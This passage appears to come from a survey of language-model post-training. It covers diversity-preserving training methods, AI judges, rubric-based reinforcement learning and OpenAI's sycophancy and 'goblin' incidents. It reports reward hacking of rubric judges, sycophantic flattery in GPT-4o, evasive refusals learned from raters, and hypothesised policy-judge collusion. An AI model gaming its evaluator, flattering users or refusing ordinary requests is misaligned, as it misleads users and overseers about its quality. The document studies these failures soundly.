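*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. It tested simple questions with many valid answers, using 100 answers per question. Its own prompt, a request for all the answers without mentioning probabilities, covered about 92% of the valid answers with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89% and 78%, respectively.

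An AI judge rated poems written with the basic version of Verbalized Sampling about as highly as those from other prompts. Asking for several responses at once lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and the quality of their responses improved when they reasoned first or wrote their lists over several turns. Nearly all answers to questions such as "Name a US state" were still correct.

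The extra variety also made the outputs more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition math questions with each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned smaller models on worked solutions to them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three math benchmarks before fine-tuning. Training on questions written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and those from lists with probabilities raised it to 36.1%.

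Writing five answers takes more time and computation than writing one, and weaker models may follow the more complicated instructions badly. A user who asks an ordinary question still gets the ordinary answer unless the developer automatically adds the longer prompt and shows one of the five answers at random.

### Choosing preference pairs for variety

Changing the preference data can alter the model's default behavior. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the DPO loss but choose the preferred and rejected responses differently. Their method, DivPO, samples many responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and forms a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. It uses the most unusual response in the high-scoring group as the preferred one and the most ordinary response in the low-scoring group as the rejected one.

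Suppose a model writes opening lines for a story about a baker. Ordinary selection might pick the best line about Elara waking before dawn as the preferred response. DivPO might instead pick a more unusual line about a health inspector that scores slightly lower, and reject a clumsy line about Elara. A preferred response can fall below the top score by at most a fraction ρ of the range of scores. A response counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses words that are rare among the other responses, or if another language model judges it to be different.

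In one test, each model generated a person's first name, birthplace and occupation 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Diversity was measured as the number of unique values divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs. When each method used new responses generated throughout training, diversity was 8.5% with DPO and 54.1% with DivPO. Their quality scores were almost the same (0.139 and 0.141), and nearly all outputs from both were correctly formatted. But training and testing used the same prompt, and this version of DivPO selected directly for rare names, cities and occupations.

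A test on short stories gave smaller gains. The trained models supplied keywords, and the original Llama model turned them into stories. A reward model scored the stories for quality.

| Source of keywords | Unique words | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

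DivPO did not measurably increase diversity when Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) tested it on broader prompts in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*. They used a benchmark called NoveltyBench to count the distinct answers each model gave when sampled repeatedly. DivPO changed the count by 0%, −6% and −4% in three models, all within the margin of error.

Samuel and colleagues think DivPO chooses from too narrow a range of answers, because it samples only from a model that has already lost many kinds. When they asked one such model ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground, it described a translucent child spirit every time. Their method, ReDiPO, therefore also samples from the base model and has the trained model rewrite those answers in its own style. After filtering out unsafe and poor answers, it pairs answers with similar reward scores and marks the more unusual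 one in each pair as preferred.

| Model | Distinct answers: base | Before ReDiPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 7.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 7.42 |

Most quality scores changed little, but Qwen's conversation score fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10, and LLaMA's accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 74% to 68%. All three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests.

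Another method, DDPO, gives more weight in the DPO loss to pairs whose preferred response is unusual. In a separate comparison on Qwen using DDPO's own prompts, it produced more distinct answers than ReDiPO (6.8 against 5.9). But it had a lower conversation score (5.3 against 7.4) and complied with more harmful requests (30% against 8%).

### Weighting entropy separately

The KL penalty does two jobs at once. KL(policy ‖ reference) equals the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy gives responses that are improbable under the reference, minus the policy's own entropy. One weight, β, therefore controls both how closely the policy follows the reference and how varied it is. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give entropy its own weight, written η here, and maximize

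expected reward + η × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The optimal policy is

policy(y) ∝ reference(y)^(β/η) × exp(r(y) / η)

This is the ordinary optimal policy with every probability raised to the power β/η and then rescaled. If η is twice β, the power is a square root, which turns the 66%, 24% and 11% in the typicality example back into 50%, 30% and 20%. With η = 1, the method is close to the preference matching of Xiao and colleagues, but it keeps the reference policy.

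The square root also makes bad answers more common. If the ordinary policy gives a good answer 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, the flattened policy gives the bad one 9% of the time. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as η grew and that intermediate values worked best. They suggest that some disagreement among raters is error, and that a policy favoring the majority filters it out. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in hh-rlhf, the dataset used in the study.

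Raising the sampling temperature has a similar purpose, but it flattens the probability distribution for each token separately, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, one story from the DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 broke down into fragments of code. With η set to twice β, the names varied and the text stayed readable.

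The trial used fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared the methods on every combination of three quality measures and three diversity measures. The new objective gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's temperature in all nine combinations. In six of them, it also beat sampling methods that discard improbable tokens.

The extra variety helped most on problems that needed many attempts. On the hardest grade-school math problems, with 128 attempts each, the new objective was 10% more accurate than ordinary DPO and 4% more accurate than DPO at a higher temperature. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where its first choice was usually good enough.

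If an automatic check identifies successful answers, training can even out the probabilities among only those answers. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that complete tasks in several steps. An expert model tries different actions from the same point in a successful run and records which ones also succeed. If the reference policy splits its probability 80–20 between two successful actions, the training target splits it 67–33 and ranks failed actions below both. On navigation, puzzle and shopping tasks, the method had the highest success rate and the widest range of successful strategies among the training methods compared, including versions of DivPO.

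### Rewarding diversity and quality together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put diversity into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the others that differ from it, and its reward is

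quality × diversity

If two of four opening lines are about Elara waking before dawn and the other two are unlike any other line, the Elara lines have a diversity of 2/3 and the others 1. If all four have a quality score of 9, the Elara lines each get a reward of 6 and the others 9. An unusual line with a quality score of only 3 would get a reward of 3, less than either Elara line.

That last result depends on where the zero of the Bradley-Terry scores is set, which is arbitrary. If ten points were added to every quality score, the poor but unusual line would get 13 and the Elara lines 12.7. Li and colleagues also tried standardizing the two scores and adding them, which worked nearly as well.

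Training used 10,000 real user prompts. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
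| Llama 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DivPO reduced variety less than GRPO did but didn't restore any. DARLING maintained or increased variety in models that had already been through preference training. However, the smaller model's 5.49 distinct answers were still far below the 8.79 that Samuel and colleagues measured for its base version.

Part of the improvement in quality came from removing a step in GRPO, which normally divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group and so magnifies tiny, possibly meaningless differences. Removing this step from ordinary GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate to 52.6%, an increase more than half as large as DARLING's. Distinct answers rose only to 2.28, so DARLING's greater variety depended on the diversity reward.

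DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses, so the test of variety wasn't independent of the training. In a separate check on mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING had a 26.9% chance of being correct in a single attempt, compared with 23.4% with GRPO. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct was 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO.

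A cruder diversity reward was easy to exploit. When Li and colleagues rewarded four-word sequences that appeared in no other response, the policy often switched languages partway through a math solution or added remarks about the problem's difficulty. Single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, below that of ordinary GRPO.

Other methods start before preference training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first continues pretraining the model on creative writing, then rewards it for quality and for variation in genre, tone, style and names. The first phase widens the range of stories that the second can reinforce. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* pairs documents with descriptions of their content during pretraining, so that later training can preserve the range of those descriptions.

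### Uniformity that the measures miss

A diversity reward protects only the kinds of variety it measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, found that two features of stories still became more uniform, the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. The usual measures of diversity don't capture either feature.

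For example, twenty stories about bakers could have different names, settings and vocabularies, yet all open with the weather and move from grief to consolation. Counts of unique words would be high, and a classifier could reasonably label the plots as different, but a person who read all twenty would notice the pattern.

According to the study's preliminary diagnosis, training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. If a reward model slightly favors consoling endings, a bonus for unusual words does not encourage other kinds of ending. A developer could add endings to the diversity measure, but would first have to notice that they had become uniform.

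### Whether prompting recovers lost variety

The same model weights can produce narrow answers to one request and varied answers to another. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers that structure a chat, such as those showing whose turn it is, make answers more alike, even at high temperatures. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the loss of variety lies in the weights, which seems to leave little for a prompt to recover, but their test changed only whether the model reasoned before answering.

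Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method, so it also leaves the weights unchanged. With it, Tülu 3's poems after DPO kept 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% when the model wrote one poem at a time. The model could evidently still write poems that it rarely produced by default.

The 67% probably overstates the recovery, because a model writing a list can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. The creative-writing tests collected 30 outputs per prompt in lists of five. If all six lists had contained the same five poems, 83% of the pairs of outputs would still have been different poems. A high average distance between outputs therefore doesn't show that the model can write many different poems.

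When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. This could mean that the model recovered what it learned in pretraining, or only that it knows which states people write about most. Nobody has comparable frequencies for jokes or stories, so the model's probabilities for those can't be checked this way.

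Other prompts have recovered much less diversity. Samuel and colleagues found that asking trained models directly for diverse answers was much less effective than ReDiPO. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), each model was shown every story that it and several other models had already written, and was told to write one as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the stories remained far more similar to one another than to stories by people.

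Prompting thus recovers some answers that training made rare, but none of these tests shows how many of the lost kinds of answers return. Researchers could measure this by sorting a base model's answers by kind, identifying the kinds that disappear after training, and counting how many return when the prompt asks for a list.

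## Experiments with AI judges in place of human ones

Human raters can share a user's mistake, miss an error in a polished answer, or prefer familiar wording. An AI judge that follows written principles might avoid some of these biases, and its labels are cheap enough to collect throughout training. But a policy can exploit an AI judge's errors too, and the judge may have learned biases from human text and ratings.

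### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human judgments of harmfulness with a language model's. Their method has two stages, and they wrote 16 short principles for each.

The first stage is critique and revision. A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and typically complies. It then criticizes its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. In the wifi example, the first answer recommends an app, while the revision calls hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers collected four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on them, along with ordinary helpful answers.

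In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave another language model both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and used the probabilities it assigned to the two answers as the label. They mixed these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the mixture. Finally, they optimized the fine-tuned model against the preference model with reinforcement learning.

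Crowdworkers judged the policy trained on AI labels for harmfulness less harmful than one trained on human labels. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the policy trained on human labels often gave replies like "I can't answer that", because earlier crowdworkers had rewarded them. Replacing the human raters therefore seems to have removed a bias they had introduced. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because Anthropic told the new crowdworkers, but not the earlier ones, to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless.

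When training went on too long, the policy overoptimized the preference model. It responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it called the idea false and harmful, then assured the user of their worth. Bai and colleagues gave examples but didn't measure how common the behavior was. The preference model was trained on both human and AI labels, so the examples don't show which caused the behavior.

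### Human and AI feedback compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback. They had Google's PaLM 2 model label pairs of responses that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the AI's labels and another on the human ones, optimized a copy of the same starting policy against each, and had people evaluate the results.

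| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting policy | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the starting policy | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless responses (64% before training) | 76% | 88% |

People had no significant preference between the policy trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels, on either summaries or helpful dialogue. The AI's labels matched the human ones on 78% of summary comparisons. This is slightly above the 73 to 77% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' raters, but Lee and colleagues tested the AI only on comparisons where the human rater had been confident, which were probably easier.

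Two policies can have equal win rates and still fail in different ways. Lee and colleagues found that the policy trained on human feedback sometimes added plausible but invented details, such as the age of a post's author. The policy trained on AI feedback wrote more run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" although that question wasn't in the posts. A small blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. Win rates also don't measure how often a policy endorses a user's false belief or how much its answers vary.

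In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the gains others had reported from AI feedback came from the feedback itself. Many open-source developers fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on comparisons made by the stronger GPT-4. The feedback stage raised most models' win rates by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers, with no feedback stage, worked as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the comparisons, the feedback added little or nothing.

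One explanation is that a weak model writes few excellent answers for the judge to choose from. The paper illustrates this with a toy problem with 100 possible answers. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile of quality and the teacher's around the 80th. Learning from comparisons of the student's own answers improves the student, but imitating the teacher improves it more. The paper doesn't extend this conclusion to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one.

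The critique still matters for newer experiments, although PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are long out of date. A gain after AI feedback may only make up for weak fine-tuning data, so it isn't evidence that the judge's preferences are sound. In this study, the same model made the comparisons and graded the final policies, so any bias it had would count as quality.

### Optimizing hard against a rubric

More recent work often uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that an AI judge checks each response against. A rubric for the bread question might give 5 points for explaining that starch recrystallizes, 3 for saying that cold speeds this up, and 2 for clear organization. A response that meets only the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10.

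A prompted judge is not fitted to a set of preference data, so there is no such set for the policy to drift away from. Lee and colleagues tested this advantage by having PaLM 2 score summaries from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the same judge's labels. Prompted judges would prevent overoptimization if outdated preference data were its only cause.

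In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the models' answers to separate benchmark questions. For the largest model, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

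A constant bias in either judge can't explain why one curve falls as the other rises, because it would only shift that judge's whole curve. A bias that changes with the policy could explain it, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers, which had come to rely on templates.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the training judge from gaps in the rubric. To measure the judge's errors, they counted how many of the criteria it had newly marked as satisfied since the previous checkpoint were rejected by all three of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

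| Training judge | Medicine, rejected | Science, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The stronger training judge made far fewer errors, but they were of similar kinds. Both judges accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, saw claims that were not in the answer, or accepted a related topic as a match.

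Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't correct for qualities the rubric omits. After a policy was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B, the three evaluation models preferred its answers to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a 7-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

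About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while only about 9% depended on checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The bread rubric has the same gap, since an answer loses no points for adding a dozen invented references. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and that changing the mix of criteria would be a better test of the cause. The judgments without a rubric also came from AI models, which could share biases.

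Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the cause by adding known biases to an AI judge. They gave a bonus to responses that used particular words or a particular format, or that included blessings or praise for the response itself. They tested each bias on instruction-following and health tasks, and a 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit six of the eight combinations of bias and task.

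The policy began exploiting a bonus for blessings on health questions after about 68 steps, but took 478 steps to exploit one for self-praise on instruction-following tasks. It exploited features sooner if they already tended to occur in good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. When trained with a bonus for self-praise on health questions, the policy scored 36.1% on a health benchmark, down from 42.8% before training. It scored 47.4% when trained without the bonus. The experiment shows that a judge's bias can cause this kind of damage, but not how strong such biases are in ordinary judges, because the bonuses were artificial.

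### Changing the reward during training

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They score all responses to a prompt in the same step on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

To see why this might help, suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average. One answer's lead comes from a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other's comes from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the lead from a single criterion is either 4 or 0, while the lead from four criteria is usually between 1 and 3. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better in several ways than from answers that exploit one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

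With half the criteria dropped, the largest model's average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4% on science, up from 50.4% without dropout, and 30.1% on medicine, up from 28.2%. Overoptimization slowed but didn't stop, as the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The experiment had only one run per condition.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing, 50% dropout has only a 12.5% chance of removing all three. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that chance to 50%, and it gave better results at every model size. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the responses led to lower scores from the stronger judge than ordinary training did.

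Dropout doesn't add a missing criterion or correct a badly written one. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training instead. A developer can also stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the evaluation models' scores peaked. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, its scores kept rising, so they didn't indicate the peak.

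If the developer uses a learned reward model, an AI judge can supply new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. New labels keep the reward model up to date, but they repeat any error the judge makes consistently.

In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own answers. Lee and colleagues tested a simple version on helpful dialogue, using the same checkpoint as both the judge and the starting policy. People preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time, so a model can improve from its own judgments.

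However, the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. If the judge also learned from the policy's answers, it could come to favor whatever the policy wrote, and a rising score would be weak evidence of better answers. Methods that update a reward model from its own scores have the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a related concern that gains on self-graded rubrics may not carry over to stronger judges. None of these experiments tested whether a prompted judge becomes harder to exploit if it learns along with the policy.

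### Whether AI judges favor agreement

There is little direct evidence on whether optimizing against an AI judge makes a policy more sycophantic. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that AI judges favor sycophantic answers. They also cite reports that policies trained on rubrics developed a flattering tone. Their own experiments measured neither effect. The closest they came was rewarding blessings, but they chose that bias themselves.

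OLMo 3's preference data provide some evidence against a strong bias toward agreement. Blank and colleagues found that responses endorsing a false premise were seldom preferred. They had an AI rater score how far each response agreed with the user, showing it the responses in random order and without marking which one was preferred. But GPT-4.1 had chosen the preferred response in only part of the dataset, so the result is little evidence about AI judges in general. An AI rater can also miss an endorsement if it doesn't recognize the user's belief as false.

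Supporters of written principles argue that an AI judge following them can avoid human raters' preference for approval. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) argues that human raters favor polite, affirming answers over ones that helpfully challenge the user. It proposes an AI judge that follows principles drawn from cognitive behavioral therapy, such as distinguishing thoughts from reality. Shapira and colleagues also favor explicit rules, but neither work tests whether an AI judge applying such rules would have its own bias toward agreement.

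Explicit criteria can help when whoever writes them knows the relevant facts. If a user praises keeping bread in the fridge, for example, a rubric can award 3 points to a response that corrects the user by saying that cold makes bread go stale faster. But if a language model writes the rubric and makes the same mistake as the user, the rubric may reward the wrong answer or leave the question out.

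Principles can also encourage flattery. Under one principle in Constitutional AI, the judge picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give. A judge that overweighted friendliness could reward reassurance even when it wasn't useful, which might explain the boilerplate from overtraining. In the example about race, the policy rejected the false claim but still validated the user, so a test that measured only agreement would have missed the problem.

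*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a way to look for values that might lead to sycophancy. A language model reads pairs of responses in which one is more sycophantic, and predicts which one a judge that strongly prioritized a given value would prefer. This could flag a risky value before training. But the prompt also explains how the value might lead to sycophancy, which could steer the model toward finding that it does. The model is also only predicting a judge's choice, and a real judge might choose differently.

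Constitutional AI can't show whether giving an AI judge principles reduces sycophancy or only changes its form, because people still made the helpfulness comparisons. A better test would have people, an AI judge without principles, and the same AI judge with principles label the same mixed pairs. Researchers could then train a policy on each set of labels and compare the policies' sycophancy.

### What AI judges do to variety

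Policies trained with AI judges can become repetitive. When Yang and colleagues trained without dropout of the judging criteria, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Every such answer to a science question reached the length limit. On science, the policy's average entropy late in training was 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 when dropout removed criteria individually, and 0.356 when it removed them in blocks.

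Since the runs differed only in which criteria counted toward the reward, the reward affected how much variety the policy kept. But this doesn't show that the judge scored repetitive answers higher. Dropout makes the reward noisier, and the noise itself may make the policy concentrate on a few answers more slowly. The training algorithm, GRPO, can also reduce a policy's variety without any AI judge, and entropy is an imperfect measure of how similar finished answers are.

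Bai and colleagues tried to make their policy's answers more varied by changing the judge's instructions and labels. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses and used many different principles when labeling. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its labels usually put nearly all the probability on one answer. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% led to less extreme responses.

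Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 points, and a label of 60% to a gap of 0.4. If two answers start out equally likely, then at β = 0.25 the larger gap makes the higher-scoring answer about 96 million times as likely as the other, while the smaller gap makes it only about 5 times as likely. Bai and colleagues judged the effect of these changes by reading the answers and did not measure diversity.

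An AI judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. Wang and colleagues and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, both cite evidence of this self-preference. We can work out what it would do to a policy by adapting Zhang and colleagues' model of typicality bias. Suppose the judge's score is the true reward plus α × log judge(y), where judge(y) is the probability that the judge would itself write response y. The optimal policy is then

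policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × judge(y)^(α/β) × exp(true reward(y) / β)

Suppose three answers are equally good. The reference policy gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the judge would give them 20%, 10% and 70% of the time.

| Strength of self-preference | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| α = β | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| α = 3β | 5% | 0.4% | 94% |

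At α = β, the most common answer changes but variety falls only slightly. At α = 3β, the policy almost always gives the answer the judge ranks highest. Developers who used the same judge could therefore end up with similar policies, even if each policy still gave varied answers. If the judge is also the reference policy, as in the simplest form of self-rewarding training, the formula becomes the one for typicality bias, and answers that were already common become more common.

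No one has measured α for self-preference in these training experiments, so the size of the effect is unknown. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of a preference for familiar text in data that included one dataset labeled by GPT-4, so AI judges may share that preference.

### Which failures carry over

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that human and AI feedback share most of their weaknesses. They compare seven alignment methods on seven conditions that could make a method fail. By their analysis, human and AI feedback are both vulnerable to five of these, including deceptive models and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing one. AI feedback is also vulnerable to a sixth, collusion between the policy and the judge.

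Combining human and AI feedback helps less when both have the same weaknesses. If human raters and an AI judge each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same errors. Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and concerns catastrophic failures, and its seven conditions don't include distributional drift, sycophancy or mode collapse. Ulurmak and Kurban also caution that similar-looking failures can have different causes.

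The experiments show that overoptimization also occurs with AI judges, both learned preference models and prompted ones. Wang and colleagues produced it by adding a bias to the judge. A learned model may fail because the policy's responses no longer resemble the model's training data, whereas a prompted judge may already have had the error that the policy learned to exploit.

Models trained with AI judges also lose variety, but we can only infer that the judges' preference for familiar or self-written text contributes to this. The evidence that AI judges contribute to sycophancy is weaker still, because the increase in OLMo 3's sycophancy after DPO could have happened even if the judge did not favor agreement.

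Some failures are specific to AI judges or more likely with them. A judge may prefer answers that resemble its own, which can pull the policy toward the judge's style. A policy can also learn to address the judge directly. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a case in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers and the judge gave them undeserved credit. Collusion, in which the judge would cooperate with the policy, is so far only a hypothesis.

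## Evidence from deployed assistants

Developers train released assistants on a larger mix of rewards than researchers use in controlled experiments, and usually only the developer can trace a fault to its source. OpenAI has published its findings on two such faults, one in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the other in a later series of models that used the word "goblin" too often.

### The GPT-4o update

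OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

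OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses a weighted mix of reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 1 point above endorsements of a user's false belief, and the thumbs signal scores endorsements 2 points above corrections. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.4 points overall. If it has 50%, endorsements lead by 0.5. With β = 0.25, a policy that initially endorses the belief 20% of the time would end up endorsing it about 5% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second.

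A weaker primary signal isn't enough to produce the second result. If the thumbs signal rewarded both kinds of answer equally, giving it more weight would only bring the endorsement rate back up toward 20%. The rate can go higher only if some part of the reward favors agreement. OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favors agreement, and that it "likely" amplified the shift.

The tests before release didn't reveal the sycophancy. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, so the test shared a bias with the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check. OpenAI released the update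 anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI knows directly what it changed, which tests it ran and how the model behaved after release, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher training data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, and the rollback reversed all the changes at once, so OpenAI couldn't tell from it which ones contributed.

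In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI described thumbs ratings there as a normal part of how it shapes its models, but in the later account it called the thumbs reward an addition, so it's unclear how it used the ratings before April.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also promised an optional early testing phase, more weight on long-term satisfaction, and a choice of default personalities, but it didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

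### A reward quirk that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the second fault, ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", to a training reward for answering in the style of "Nerdy", a personality that OpenAI later offered. ChatGPT's use of the word rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". It used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

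To find the source, OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other responses to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with these words higher. Those responses may also have been more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. But by the covariance formula, the words would become more common even if the reward favored only the playfulness.

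OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt requested the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that request. Shapira and colleagues' theory leaves out this kind of effect, where training on some prompts changes responses to others.

The habit also appeared in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common and developers then use the resulting answers as fine-tuning examples. Someone who compared only GPT-5.5's checkpoints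 could have found the habit after supervised fine-tuning and wrongly concluded that no reward was involved.

OpenAI's account of the Nerdy reward is better evidence about a reward than its account of GPT-4o, because OpenAI examined the reward scores and could count how often a word appeared. But it didn't report a comparison of training runs that differed only in the Nerdy reward.

### How often released models side with users

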